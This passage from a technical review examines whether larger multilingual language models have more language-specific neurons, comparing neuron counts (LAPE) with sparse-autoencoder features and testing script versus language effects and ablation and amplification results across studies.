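| Limited capacity forces languages to share | Depends on which effect is stronger, faster learning or lower pressure | Larger model shares less |

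Published comparisons of BLOOM and LLaMA-2 sizes use finished models, which corresponds roughly to the column for equal tokens. All three explanations are compatible with more sharing in that column, so these comparisons can't distinguish them. Chen and colleagues' comparison of model generations can't either, because it shows what can change without an increase in size but doesn't test the effect of increasing it.

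A decisive experiment would train at least five sizes of one model design, from perhaps 100 million to 10 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order with the same tokenizer. The ratio of depth to width should stay as constant as possible. The text should include equal amounts of closely related languages, such as French and Spanish, and unrelated ones, such as Arabic and Chinese. Researchers would save each model at regular intervals, count its language-specific neurons with one fixed cutoff, and plot their share against training tokens and against loss. If the curves for all sizes coincide when plotted against loss, size affects the share only by making models learn faster.

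Each size would need several training runs with different random starting weights to show how much the share of language-specific neurons varies by chance. A second series trained on 90% English text would show whether the effect of size depends on the language mix. When one language dominates, a small model might have too little capacity left for the others, while a large one could still learn them well.

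The smaller models in such a series would take little compute to train. Riemenschneider and Frank trained their 257-million-parameter model in 72 hours on one graphics processor. A first version wouldn't require any training, because BigScience has published checkpoints for several sizes of BLOOM. Riemenschneider and Frank excluded two apparently corrupted checkpoints from each of the two BLOOM models they studied, but the remaining checkpoints would allow a comparison of the models with 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters at similar loss. That is only about a thirteenfold range, so finding no effect of size in BLOOM would be weak evidence about models with 70 billion parameters or more.

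## Whether to count neurons or learned features

If single neurons are the wrong thing to count, comparing even a carefully controlled series of models would give a misleading answer. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) consider neuron-based methods sometimes unreliable because of superposition, where a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. They and others therefore study learned features, which a separately trained tool extracts from the model's activity.

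### Languages without neurons of their own

Suppose a model has only four neurons for telling six languages apart, and each language activates a different pair:

| Language | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spanish | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chinese | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vietnamese | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Arabic | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hindi | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

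Every neuron is active in three languages, so each has a LAPE score of ln 3, or about 1.10, and none is a single-language neuron. But the next layer can still detect French perfectly by adding neurons 1 and 2, which gives 2 for French and at most 1 for any other language.

Superposition can also make a neuron look shared between languages when it isn't. A neuron that responds to French verb endings and to Chinese place names is active in both languages but performs a different function in each.

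Suppose a larger model has six neurons for the same task and uses one for each language. The share of single-language neurons rises from zero to 100%, but the model makes the same distinctions as before. Larger models could therefore have more single-language neurons just because they need less superposition, without processing languages any more separately.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

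A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activity of a finished model. It takes the activity x at one layer, computes a long list of feature activations f, and tries to rebuild x from them:

f = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc), and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping most of the values in f at zero. Some versions penalise the sum of the activations, and others keep only the k largest. Each column of W_dec is a learned feature, which is a direction in the model's activity, and together the columns form the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), the dictionary has R times as many features as x has numbers, and the researcher chooses R.

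A dictionary of six features could undo the superposition in the example. The French feature would have encoder weights of (1, 1, 0, 0) and a bias of −1. French text gives it an activation of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and text in any other language gives it zero. The feature's LAPE score is therefore zero, although both neurons it reads from score at least 1.10.

Real autoencoders reproduce a model's activity less exactly. For *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary autoencoders on four models with about 1 billion parameters each, and these reproduced 81% to 87% of the variance in the models' activity. A feature count misses anything in the remaining 13% to 19%, which could include more of some languages than of others.

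Deng and colleagues applied existing autoencoders to Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the same sentences in ten languages. They scored each feature by its average activation in one language minus its average in the other nine. For most languages, one feature per layer scored far higher than the rest. Removing the directions of a language's top two features from the hidden state raised the model's loss much more in that language than in the others. French and Spanish were again hard to separate. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish.

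This method ranks features but sets no cutoff for counting them as language-specific, so it can't show whether Gemma 2 9B has more such features than Gemma 2 2B, even though the study includes both.

### SAE-LAPE in Llama 3.2 1B

Counting language-specific features requires a cutoff. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) introduced one in SAE-LAPE, which adapts LAPE to learned features. The study tested Llama 3.2 1B in 15 languages, with about 40,000 to 120,000 tokens per language. EleutherAI had already trained an autoencoder on the feed-forward output of each of the model's 16 layers. Each autoencoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 32 are active on any token.

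LAPE's usual activity threshold, the 95th percentile, would be only 0.0007 for features because they are rarely active. Andrylie and colleagues instead required that, in at least one language, a feature be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples. They then assigned the feature to every language in which its activation probability was at least half its highest. A feature with probabilities of 0.60 in French and 0.25 in Spanish counts only as French, but with 0.35 in Spanish it would count as both.

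They call a feature language-specific if it belongs to exactly one language. As they describe the procedure, they don't select features by entropy score, although most of the selected features have low entropy. A weakness of the relative rule is that a feature at 0.60 in French and 0.29 in all 14 other languages would also count as specific to French.

SAE-LAPE found 540 language-specific features among the 2.1 million, or about 0.03%, and another 503 that several languages share. Most of the language-specific features are in the middle and late layers, as are the features shared by two to eight languages. Features shared by nine or more languages are concentrated in the early and middle layers. In this model, LAPE's neurons are distributed across the layers similarly to the language-specific features.

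The scarcity of language-specific features in the first layers doesn't fit well with the idea that these layers convert each language into a shared representation. Lindsey and colleagues found highly language-specific features in the early layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The 98% condition may explain the difference. An early feature for one French word ending would be absent from many French sentences, so SAE-LAPE would exclude it.

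Andrylie and colleagues also compared the effects of suppressing features and neurons. To suppress a feature, they subtracted its direction, scaled by a fixed fraction of its maximum activation, at every token. They suppressed the neurons chosen by LAPE in the same way. The table shows some of the resulting rises in perplexity for the weakest suppression they tried.

| Language suppressed | Features: own language | Features: worst-hit other language | Neurons: own language | Neurons: worst-hit other language |
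|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 484.0 | 11.0 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Italian | 65.2 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Hindi | 20.8 | 27.4 | 0.5 | 20.3 |
| Spanish | 18.5 | 6.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| French | 2.5 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 4.8 |

Suppressing the features did far more damage to their own language in most of these rows. Even the Hindi result favours the features. Suppressing them tripled perplexity on Hindi text, from a normal level of about 10, and raised it by about 45% on Turkish text, the worst hit, from about 62. Suppressing the Hindi neurons hardly affected Hindi but still raised Turkish perplexity by a third.

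This is decent evidence that features separate languages better than LAPE's neurons do in this model, although the advantage is small for French. The test subtracts the same amount whether or not the feature is active, so it isn't a true ablation. Stronger suppression also did damage that perplexity in one language doesn't measure. Suppressing the Portuguese features across all layers cut accuracy on an English test of pronoun reference from 81% to 51%, roughly chance.

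Learned features are also sometimes less specific to one language than the theory suggests. One feature that SAE-LAPE assigned to Turkish responds even more strongly to verb endings in Romance languages.

### Feature overlap at two model sizes

Andrylie and colleagues also applied SAE-LAPE to Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but they give the feature counts only in charts and don't discuss how the counts change with model size. Two newer studies compare sizes within one model generation.

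*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, studied features for toxic language in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. For each of 13 languages, the team took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts and recorded which features were active anywhere in each text. They ranked the features by how much more often they were active in toxic texts and kept the top ten in every layer. They then compared these sets between languages by dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one.

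The overlap was highest in the middle layers and between related languages, and the team describes it as "somewhat stronger and more stable" in the larger model. They plot the average overlap for each layer but don't state the values. Each set has only ten features, so a small difference in overlap means little. If two languages share three features, their overlap is 3/17, or 18%, and a fourth shared feature raises it to 4/16, or 25%.

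In a stricter test, the team used the features found in English to detect toxic text in the other languages. This also worked better and more consistently in Qwen3-8B. Both models reached an F1 above 0.90 on English, so the larger model's advantage probably isn't just that it detects toxicity better in general. But ten features for one concept are a tiny fraction of what a model represents. The larger model's top ten might also depend less on which texts were sampled. Comparing the top features from two halves of the English data would show how much overlap to expect when the language is the same.

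Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, used school mathematics instead. Five models attempted the same 250 problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, writing out their reasoning. For each model, Bogdanov and Huang kept only the problems it solved in all six languages and trained autoencoders on its activity in the layers where the languages were most alike. In these autoencoders, 128 features can be active at a time. The shared fraction is the proportion of these 128 that are active in both languages of a pair at the same distance from the end of the reasoning.

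They trained two autoencoders per layer. The baseline version was trained only to reconstruct the activity. The geometry-invariant version was also trained to produce similar features for text from the same problem, regardless of language.

| Model | Problems kept | Layers tested | Shared fraction, baseline | Shared fraction, geometry-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 151 | 16–26 | 11–62% | 16–67% |
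| Qwen3-4B | 202 | 21–34 | 13–51% | 24–69% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 | 11–27 | 4–6% | 1–17% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 63 | 1–20 | 1–17% | 9–39% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 137 | 15–30 | 87–96% | 85–94% |

The two Qwen models give similar results. In both, the baseline fraction starts below 16% and rises towards the output, where it is slightly lower in the larger model. The differences between model families are much larger. Bogdanov and Huang suggest that architecture matters more than scale, but training data could explain the differences between families equally well. The size comparison also covers only a little more than a doubling of parameters.

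Much of Gemma's figure of about 90% may have nothing to do with meaning, which would make it weaker evidence for a shared representation than it looks. Bogdanov and Huang replaced the values of shared features with values from another language and measured how much the model's next prediction changed. In Gemma, values from a different problem disturbed the prediction no more than values from the same problem. They attribute this to Gemma sharing about 90% of its active features whatever the problem is. Lindsey and colleagues compared their overlaps with those of unrelated paragraphs, but the shared fractions in the table have no such baseline. Across the five models, the most consistently shared features also tended to mark the end of the reasoning, such as the final punctuation or the verb that introduces the answer.

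### How the dictionary affects the count

The choice of autoencoder affects the result even when the model and the number of features stay the same. The last two columns of the table show that in layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B, the shared fraction is 18% with one autoencoder and 45% with the other.

Dictionary size can also matter in a different way. Suppose a model represents a French past-tense verb as the sum of a past-tense direction and a French direction, and treats plurals and questions, and Spanish and Chinese, the same way. A dictionary of six features can hold three shared grammatical features and three language features, with two active on each word. A dictionary of nine can hold one feature for each combination, such as "French past tense", with only one active on each word. Training favours dictionaries that need few active features, so it may well produce the combined features. Each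 of the nine features then serves only one language, although the model is the same.

None of these multilingual studies measures how often shared features split in this way, so a comparison of model sizes needs matched dictionaries. But researchers can match dictionaries by the number of features, by the ratio of features to hidden-state width, or by both that ratio and the number of features active at once.

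| Study | Models | Features per layer | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrylie and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 65,000 and 131,000 | Number not matched |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3-1.7B and 8B | 32,000 and 64,000 | Ratio (16 times the hidden state) |
| Bogdanov and Huang | Qwen3-1.7B and 4B | 8,192 and 10,240 | Ratio (4 times) and active features (128) |

No study uses the same number of features at both sizes. With a fixed ratio, the larger model gets a larger dictionary, so splitting could make its features look more language-specific. If this happened in Qwen3-8B, the true increase in overlap is larger than reported. The error could also go the other way, because a larger model may represent so many more concepts that even twice as many features describe it more coarsely, and coarse features are more likely to be shared.

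The number of features active on each token also limits the count. In the autoencoders that SAE-LAPE uses, this number is at most 32, so the activation probabilities of all features in a layer add up to at most 32 for each language. Fewer than 320 features per layer can therefore exceed the 10% threshold for a given language. The same limit would apply to a larger model analysed with this setting, however many language-specific features it had.

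The autoencoder's training data also affects the count. EleutherAI trained its autoencoders on text that was 74% English, with the rest in German, Spanish, French and Italian. All five languages have fewer language-specific features in SAE-LAPE than the other ten. German has 13, for example, and Russian has 26. Andrylie and colleagues suggest that the English features may be narrower and so too rare to pass the activity conditions. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) warns that autoencoders trained only on English can represent features of rarer languages weakly or lose them. Both effects could occur at once, since a language with little text in the training data might get a few broad features that are easy to count and lose most of its finer ones.

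Results from different studies are hard to combine even when the method has the same name. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses SAE-LAPE, as Andrylie and colleagues do, but it assigns a feature to a language only if the feature's activation probability in that language is at least 80% of its highest in any language, rather than 50%. A feature with probabilities of 0.60 in French and 0.35 in Spanish would be shared under the 50% threshold but specific to French under the 80% threshold.

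Using a single dictionary of features for several models would remove some of these problems. Ognev and colleagues point out that separately trained autoencoders disagree on most features even when only their random starting weights differ. Their method gives each model its own encoder and decoder but uses the same dictionary for all of them. On four models from different families, it kept 96.6% of the variance that separate autoencoders explained, and it can add further models without changing the dictionary. They haven't used it to compare languages or model sizes. A comparison of sizes could miss features that only the larger model has, because the training pushes the models towards using the same features.

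The Qwen autoencoders already allow a more direct check. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, has the same hidden-state width as Qwen3-1.7B, and the team released a dictionary of 32,000 features per layer for each. The larger model also has a dictionary with 128,000 features. Repeating the toxicity test on that model with both dictionaries would roughly show how much the dictionary alone changes the overlap, although the wider one also allows twice as many active features.

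### Single-language neurons behind shared features

A larger model can have more language-specific neurons and also more overlap between the features its languages use. Suppose one neuron responds to the French word for "large" and another to the Chinese word, and both write the same direction into the hidden state. An autoencoder gives one shared feature for largeness, while LAPE-style counting gives two neurons that each respond to one language. If a larger model adds such neurons for Vietnamese and Hindi, it has two more single-language neurons, and two more languages share the feature.

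Researchers could test whether this happens. The feed-forward output is the sum of what its neurons write, so each neuron's contribution to a feature, before the bias and the cutoff at zero, is

contribution = neuron's activation × (its outgoing weights · the feature's encoder weights).

Researchers could compute how much of each shared feature's input comes from single-language neurons. The autoencoders for Llama 3.2 1B would be suitable because EleutherAI trained them on the neurons' combined output. If single-language neurons supplied a greater share of the input to shared features in larger models, then larger models could both dedicate more neurons to single languages and rely more on a shared representation.

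The existing feature studies don't establish much. One found slightly more feature sharing across languages in the larger of two Qwen models, but only for a single concept. The other found almost no difference over a smaller range of model sizes. These findings don't conflict with the neuron results, but neither study counted language-specific neurons in the models it examined.

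## Whether the selected neurons encode a language, a script or a task ability

Counting the selected neurons can show how the share of language-specific neurons changes with model size only if those neurons encode languages. A neuron that is active mainly on Hindi text might respond to Hindi words or grammar, or to any text in Devanagari, the script that Hindi uses. If no other language in the test uses Devanagari, LAPE can't distinguish these two cases.

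### The same language in another script

In April 2026, *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* tried to separate script from language by romanising text (rewriting it in Latin letters). The study used Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and the same sentences in eleven languages. A program romanised the sentences in the nine languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, including Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Korean. The Hindi word for water, पानी, becomes "pānī", and a second version drops the accents.

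For each version of the text, the study used LAPE to select neurons and SAE-LAPE to select learned features. It measured overlap as the number of neurons or features selected in both versions divided by the number selected in at least one.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the units selected for a language in its own script and for the same language in Latin letters had an overlap mostly below 0.3, for both neurons and features. Neuron overlap peaked at about 0.3 near the middle of the model, while feature overlap stayed low in every layer. Removing accents alone changed many of the selected units. Romanised text also shared almost no units with English, so the model doesn't simply process Hindi in Latin letters as English.

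Scrambling word order had a much smaller effect. The overlap between the units selected on normal and scrambled text was around 0.6, and often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean. The selected units therefore depend far more on which words and characters appear than on word order.

This is good evidence that the neurons respond to the written form of a language, but weaker evidence that they respond to its script, because romanising a text changes its tokens as well as its characters. It removes the input that activates a neuron for the Hindi word for water, just as it does for a neuron that responds to a Devanagari character.

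Comparing languages that share a script is a better way to tell whether neurons encode a language or its script. Indonesian shares the Latin alphabet with English, French, Spanish and Vietnamese, but the method that compares activation distributions found more single-language neurons for Indonesian than for any other language in Llama-3.1-8B, so script can't explain those neurons. Chinese had hardly any neurons of its own in that model and shared most of its other selected neurons with Japanese. The characters the two languages have in common are a plausible explanation for this overlap.

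The design of the test probably also lowers the overlap. The study ran LAPE separately on the original and the romanised texts, and LAPE scores each neuron against all the languages in a run. English text is the same in both runs, yet LAPE selected some English neurons only in the original run. They must have dropped out because the other languages changed. For example, a neuron that responds to Latin letters is specific to English and Spanish in the original run, but in the romanised run it is active in all eleven languages. Hindi neurons could drop out in the same way if they also respond to romanised Marathi or Bengali. Putting both versions of Hindi into a single run, as if they were two languages, would avoid this problem.

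### What survives a change of script

The average overlap between scripts was about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. If each version of a language had 500 neurons, the two versions would share about 99 in the smaller model and 200 in the larger one. The study emphasises that scripts remain largely separate at 8 billion parameters, but the increase is at least as relevant to the question about size. Because LAPE selects 1% of neurons in both models, chance overlap should be about the same in each.

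One likely reason for the increase is that the larger model understands romanised text better. In the study, the models translated text into English, and their translations were scored with BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference translation. The score for romanised Hindi rose from 0.14 in the smaller model to 0.42 in the larger one, while the score for Hindi in its own script rose from 0.58 to 0.72.

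The study uses these scores to argue that the larger model understands romanised text but still processes it separately. The argument is convincing for Russian, where Llama-3-8B scored 0.67 on romanised text and 0.75 on Cyrillic, but much less so for Korean, where the scores were 0.14 and 0.68. The two Llama models differ in training as well as size, so the higher overlap may not come from size alone.

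The neurons that LAPE selected in both the original and the romanised script seem to track more than spelling. The study tested how well each neuron's average activation in a language predicted that language's family, grammar and sound system. These neurons predicted them best, although the study covered few languages. So at least a minority of language-specific neurons may respond to properties that a language keeps in any script.

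The study also tried to measure how much the models depend on these neurons by replacing the neurons' activations on Hindi text with their average activations on English text, and vice versa. Each number below is the perplexity after the replacement divided by the perplexity before it.

| Neurons replaced | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi, selected in both scripts | 1.05 | 1.06 |
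| Hindi, selected only in Devanagari | 0.31 | 7.74 |
| English, selected in both runs | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| English, selected only in the original run | 1.50 | 0.82 |

For the neurons selected in only one run, the results are opposite at the two model sizes. According to the study, the smaller model's perplexity on Hindi fell because it switched to fluent English. But switching to English should make a fixed Hindi text harder to predict, so this explanation works only if the study measured perplexity on the model's own output.

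The perplexities are also implausible. The published ratios and differences imply a perplexity of roughly 2,350 for the unmodified Llama-3.2-1B on ordinary English sentences, but Andrylie and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 10 for the same model on Hindi.

The study also draws conflicting conclusions about the neurons that stay selected when the script changes. It concludes in the main text that the models depend on these neurons, but in the appendix that the neurons aren't important for generating text. The table fits the appendix better, but the measurements are too doubtful to show which conclusion is right.

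In the sample outputs, the models began to mix scripts within single words when the study zeroed the neurons that were still selected after word scrambling. For instance, they started a Hindi word in Devanagari and finished it in Latin letters. Zeroing random neurons didn't cause this, so some of the selected neurons seem to help keep spelling consistent.

### Character neurons in a count of languages

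Suppose a model has 100 neurons for Devanagari characters and 20 for Hindi words. If Hindi is the only language in the test that uses Devanagari, all 120 count as single-language neurons. Adding Marathi, which uses the same script, leaves only 20, because the other 100 respond to both languages. In a test with Hindi, Thai, Tamil and Korean, which all use different scripts, hundreds of neurons could count as single-language even though they mostly handle characters.

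Counting neurons that respond to a script as language neurons could distort a comparison of model sizes. Suppose a smaller model has 100 neurons for Devanagari characters and 20 for Hindi words, while a larger model has 200 and 20. The count of Hindi neurons would rise from 120 to 220, although all the additional neurons process characters.

Testing at least two languages per script would do much to show whether the selected neurons encode a language or a script. Hindi and Urdu would allow the opposite check, because they share most of their everyday vocabulary and grammar but use different scripts. Neurons that are active for both would be good candidates for encoding language rather than script, and the comparison wouldn't need artificial romanised text.

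### Changing the neurons during a task

Even neurons that encode a language may not help a model perform tasks in it. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on two tasks in English, XNLI and XQuAD, and tested them in other languages. The model judges whether one sentence follows from another in XNLI, and answers a question with an excerpt from a given passage in XQuAD.

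During the test, they replaced the activations of the test language's neurons with fixed values. The table shows the results for LAPE's neurons when the value was either zero or the neuron's average on Wikipedia text in that language. XNLI scores are accuracies, and XQuAD scores are F1, which measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Task and language | Llama: unchanged | Llama: average | Llama: zero | Mistral: unchanged | Mistral: average | Mistral: zero |
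|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 80.4 | 79.2 |
| XNLI, Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.4 | 76.1 | 69.8 | 74.9 |
| XNLI, Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 68.5 | 66.8 | 66.5 | 66.9 |
| XQuAD, Vietnamese | 73.5 | 72.9 | 69.2 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 45.0 |
| XQuAD, Hindi | 64.1 | 65.5 | 49.9 | 66.9 | 65.9 | 51.7 |
| XQuAD, Chinese | 77.5 | 62.8 | 63.2 | 74.9 | 74.0 | 53.3 |

Setting the neurons to their averages improved only four of the twelve scores, by at most 2.2 points, and the largest loss was 14.7 points. Scores also didn't improve consistently with higher or lower fixed values, or with a second selection method that ranked neurons by how often they were strongly active in one language, without comparing languages.

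Mondal and colleagues write that setting the neurons to zero doesn't degrade performance significantly. This is true of XNLI, where no score fell by more than 1.5 points, but XQuAD scores fell by 4 to 30 points.

The difference between the tasks may indicate what the neurons do. In XNLI, the model chooses one of three labels, so it must understand the language but not write it. In XQuAD, the answer itself is in the test language. When the researchers set Llama's Chinese neurons to their average values, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 56% to 10%, much more steeply than F1. The model often still found roughly the right text but could no longer give it exactly. XQuAD also requires closer reading than XNLI, though, so the larger losses could partly reflect worse comprehension.

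They also tried fine-tuning with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. They limited the correction in the feed-forward layers to English neurons, the test language's neurons or both. In Llama, XNLI accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of its original level in every case, and training random neurons gave similar results.

This experiment was unlikely to find a gain. The training text was in English, which leaves Hindi neurons mostly inactive, so training could change them very little. The researchers also trained the attention layers in every version, where the model could learn the task. Accuracy rose when Chen and colleagues trained selected neurons on text in the languages they wanted to improve. The results of Mondal and colleagues are good evidence that adjusting these neurons doesn't carry a skill from English into Hindi, but they do little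 to show that Hindi neurons contribute nothing to Hindi tasks.

### Amplifying the neurons

*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* applied LAPE across 18 languages to two sizes each of Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs-v3, a model family for Southeast Asian languages. To amplify a language's neurons, it set each neuron to its highest average activation on any sentence in that language.

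Its headline result is an average success rate of 92% in shifting the three smaller models towards a target language. The test used facts such as "Dublin is the capital city of Ireland" and compared the probability of the answer in two languages:

δ = log P(answer in target language) − log P(answer in source language).

A fact counts as a success if amplification raises δ by any amount. If the probability of the Chinese word for Ireland rises from one in a million to two in a million while that of "Ireland" stays the same, that is a success, even though the model would still answer in English. The 92% therefore isn't comparable with the lower success rates of Gurgurov and colleagues, who counted only answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave in the target language.

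The translation experiment is a much better test. The models translated English sentences using a prompt that either named the target language or just asked for a translation into "the target language". The scores are BLEU, where a higher score means the translation's wording is closer to a reference translation.

| Model and target language | Language not named: unchanged | Language not named: amplified | Language named: unchanged | Language named: amplified |
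|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeaLLMs-v3 7B, French | 0.3 | 25.0 | 30.5 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Indonesian | 1.1 | 25.0 | 21.3 | 23.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Italian | 1.2 | 14.6 | 15.9 | 14.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, French | 0.6 | 4.5 | 41.9 | 37.7 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 7B, Swahili | 0.4 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

In the first three rows, amplifying the neurons did nearly as much as naming the language in the prompt, or more. When the prompt already named the language, amplification changed little and often made the translation slightly worse. SeaLLMs-v3 was poor at translating into Swahili, and amplifying its Swahili neurons didn't change that. Amplification seems to affect which language the model writes in without making it better at translating. It doesn't always produce the intended language, as Gemma's French result shows.

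Amplifying a language's own neurons also had little effect on other tasks. Average accuracy changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 points across the six models and three multiple-choice tests, although some individual languages gained more. Amplifying another language's neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 7.2 points on the two commonsense tests, XCOPA and XWinograd, but had little effect on exam questions.

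Amplifying the wrong language's neurons lowered XCOPA accuracy by 1.7 points in Qwen2.5 0.5B and 6.0 points in Qwen2.5 7B. Each XCOPA question has two options, so guessing gives 50%, and the unmodified models averaged only 54.7% and 62.9%. The smaller model therefore lost 36% of its advantage over guessing and the larger one 46%. The difference between the models is much smaller by this measure, so the raw losses overstate any evidence that neurons in the larger model are more specialised.

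### Languages with many neurons and little ability

In the study, languages with little training text have high neuron counts in some models but not others. Its table lists 1,644 neurons for Quechua and 1,231 for Swahili in Gemma 2 2B, but only 189 for Portuguese and 65 for English. Qwen2.5 shows the same pattern, but in SeaLLMs-v3, French and Dutch have far more neurons than Quechua.

Script may explain part of the high count for Tamil, which has its own alphabet, but not the high counts for Quechua and Swahili, which use Latin letters. Many of the selected neurons could respond to unfamiliar text in general, so these languages may not need more neurons of their own, contrary to what the study suggests. Quechua, Swahili and Haitian Creole are unrelated but share some of their selected neurons, which would be expected if those neurons responded to words that the tokenizer splits into many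 small pieces.

Having many selected neurons for a language doesn't make a model good at it. All six models scored between 49% and 51.2% on XCOPA in Quechua, which is no better than guessing. English had the fewest selected neurons but was the best language for every model on XWinograd, though Gemma 2 9B did about as well in Russian.

As printed, the table lists fewer selected neurons for the larger model in each family for nearly every language, but at least one count is too high for the 1% quota. Qwen2.5 0.5B has 24 layers with 4,864 neurons each, or 116,736 in total, so the quota allows at most about 1,167. The table lists 1,426 for Quechua alone. If the columns for the two Qwen sizes were swapped by mistake, the correct order would bring the numbers within the quota, and the larger model would have more selected neurons instead of fewer. The table also labels these whole numbers "proportions".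 Until these problems are resolved, it can't be used as evidence about model size.

### Controlling the language or carrying the ability

These results may mean that the selected neurons control the output language, while the ability to reason and recall facts lies in parts of the model that all languages share. The translation results are the best evidence for this interpretation, which also fits Tang and colleagues' finding that steering LLaMA-2 70B changed the language of its answers far more than their quality.

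But these interventions could hardly have shown anything else, because they fix each neuron at one value on every token. Suppose a French neuron responds to past-tense endings. On real text, it is active on some words and not on others, and later layers can use this to identify past-tense verbs. Fixing its value removes that information and leaves only the signal that the text is French. A fixed value can therefore reveal control over the output language but can't amplify an ability that depends on when the neuron is active.

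The number of neurons is also hard to explain if all they do is set the language. A choice among seven languages takes less than three bits, but LAPE assigns thousands of neurons to most of the languages in LLaMA-2 70B. Many could be redundant copies of the same signal, but it seems more likely that they also help with vocabulary, spelling and word endings.

Alternatively, the selection may miss many of the neurons that matter for tasks. For example, the distribution-based method found a largely different set of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, which mattered more for reading and mathematics than the ones LAPE selected. The language-specific neurons that Zhao and colleagues found in Vicuna's early layers are far from the output, so they probably help the model read a language as well as write it.

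The two readings could both be partly right, and three experiments would help to tell how much each explains:

- Researchers could ablate Hindi neurons while the model answers Hindi questions in English and English questions in Hindi. If the neurons only control the output, the damage should be limited to answers in Hindi.
- They could replace the neurons' activations on one Hindi sentence with those from another Hindi sentence. This would keep the signal that the text is Hindi but scramble everything else. If accuracy fell while the answers stayed in Hindi, the neurons would have to carry more than the choice of language.
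- They could search directly for neurons whose removal lowers accuracy only on Hindi tasks, then check how many of them LAPE had selected. A low number would support the reading that the selection misses important neurons.

If the number of selected neurons grows with model size, the implications depend on which reading is correct. If the neurons mainly control output, a larger model with more French neurons may have a more detailed or more redundant system for writing French, while still reasoning in a representation shared by all languages. Both views about larger models could then be correct. They could also both be correct if single-language neurons feed shared features.

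If the selection misses important neurons, the growth in language-specific neurons is uncertain. LAPE might find 1,000 of the 4,000 neurons that matter only for French in a small model, and 3,000 of 5,000 in a larger one. The count would triple, although the true number grew by only a quarter. If the larger model had several times as many neurons in total, the true share would have fallen.
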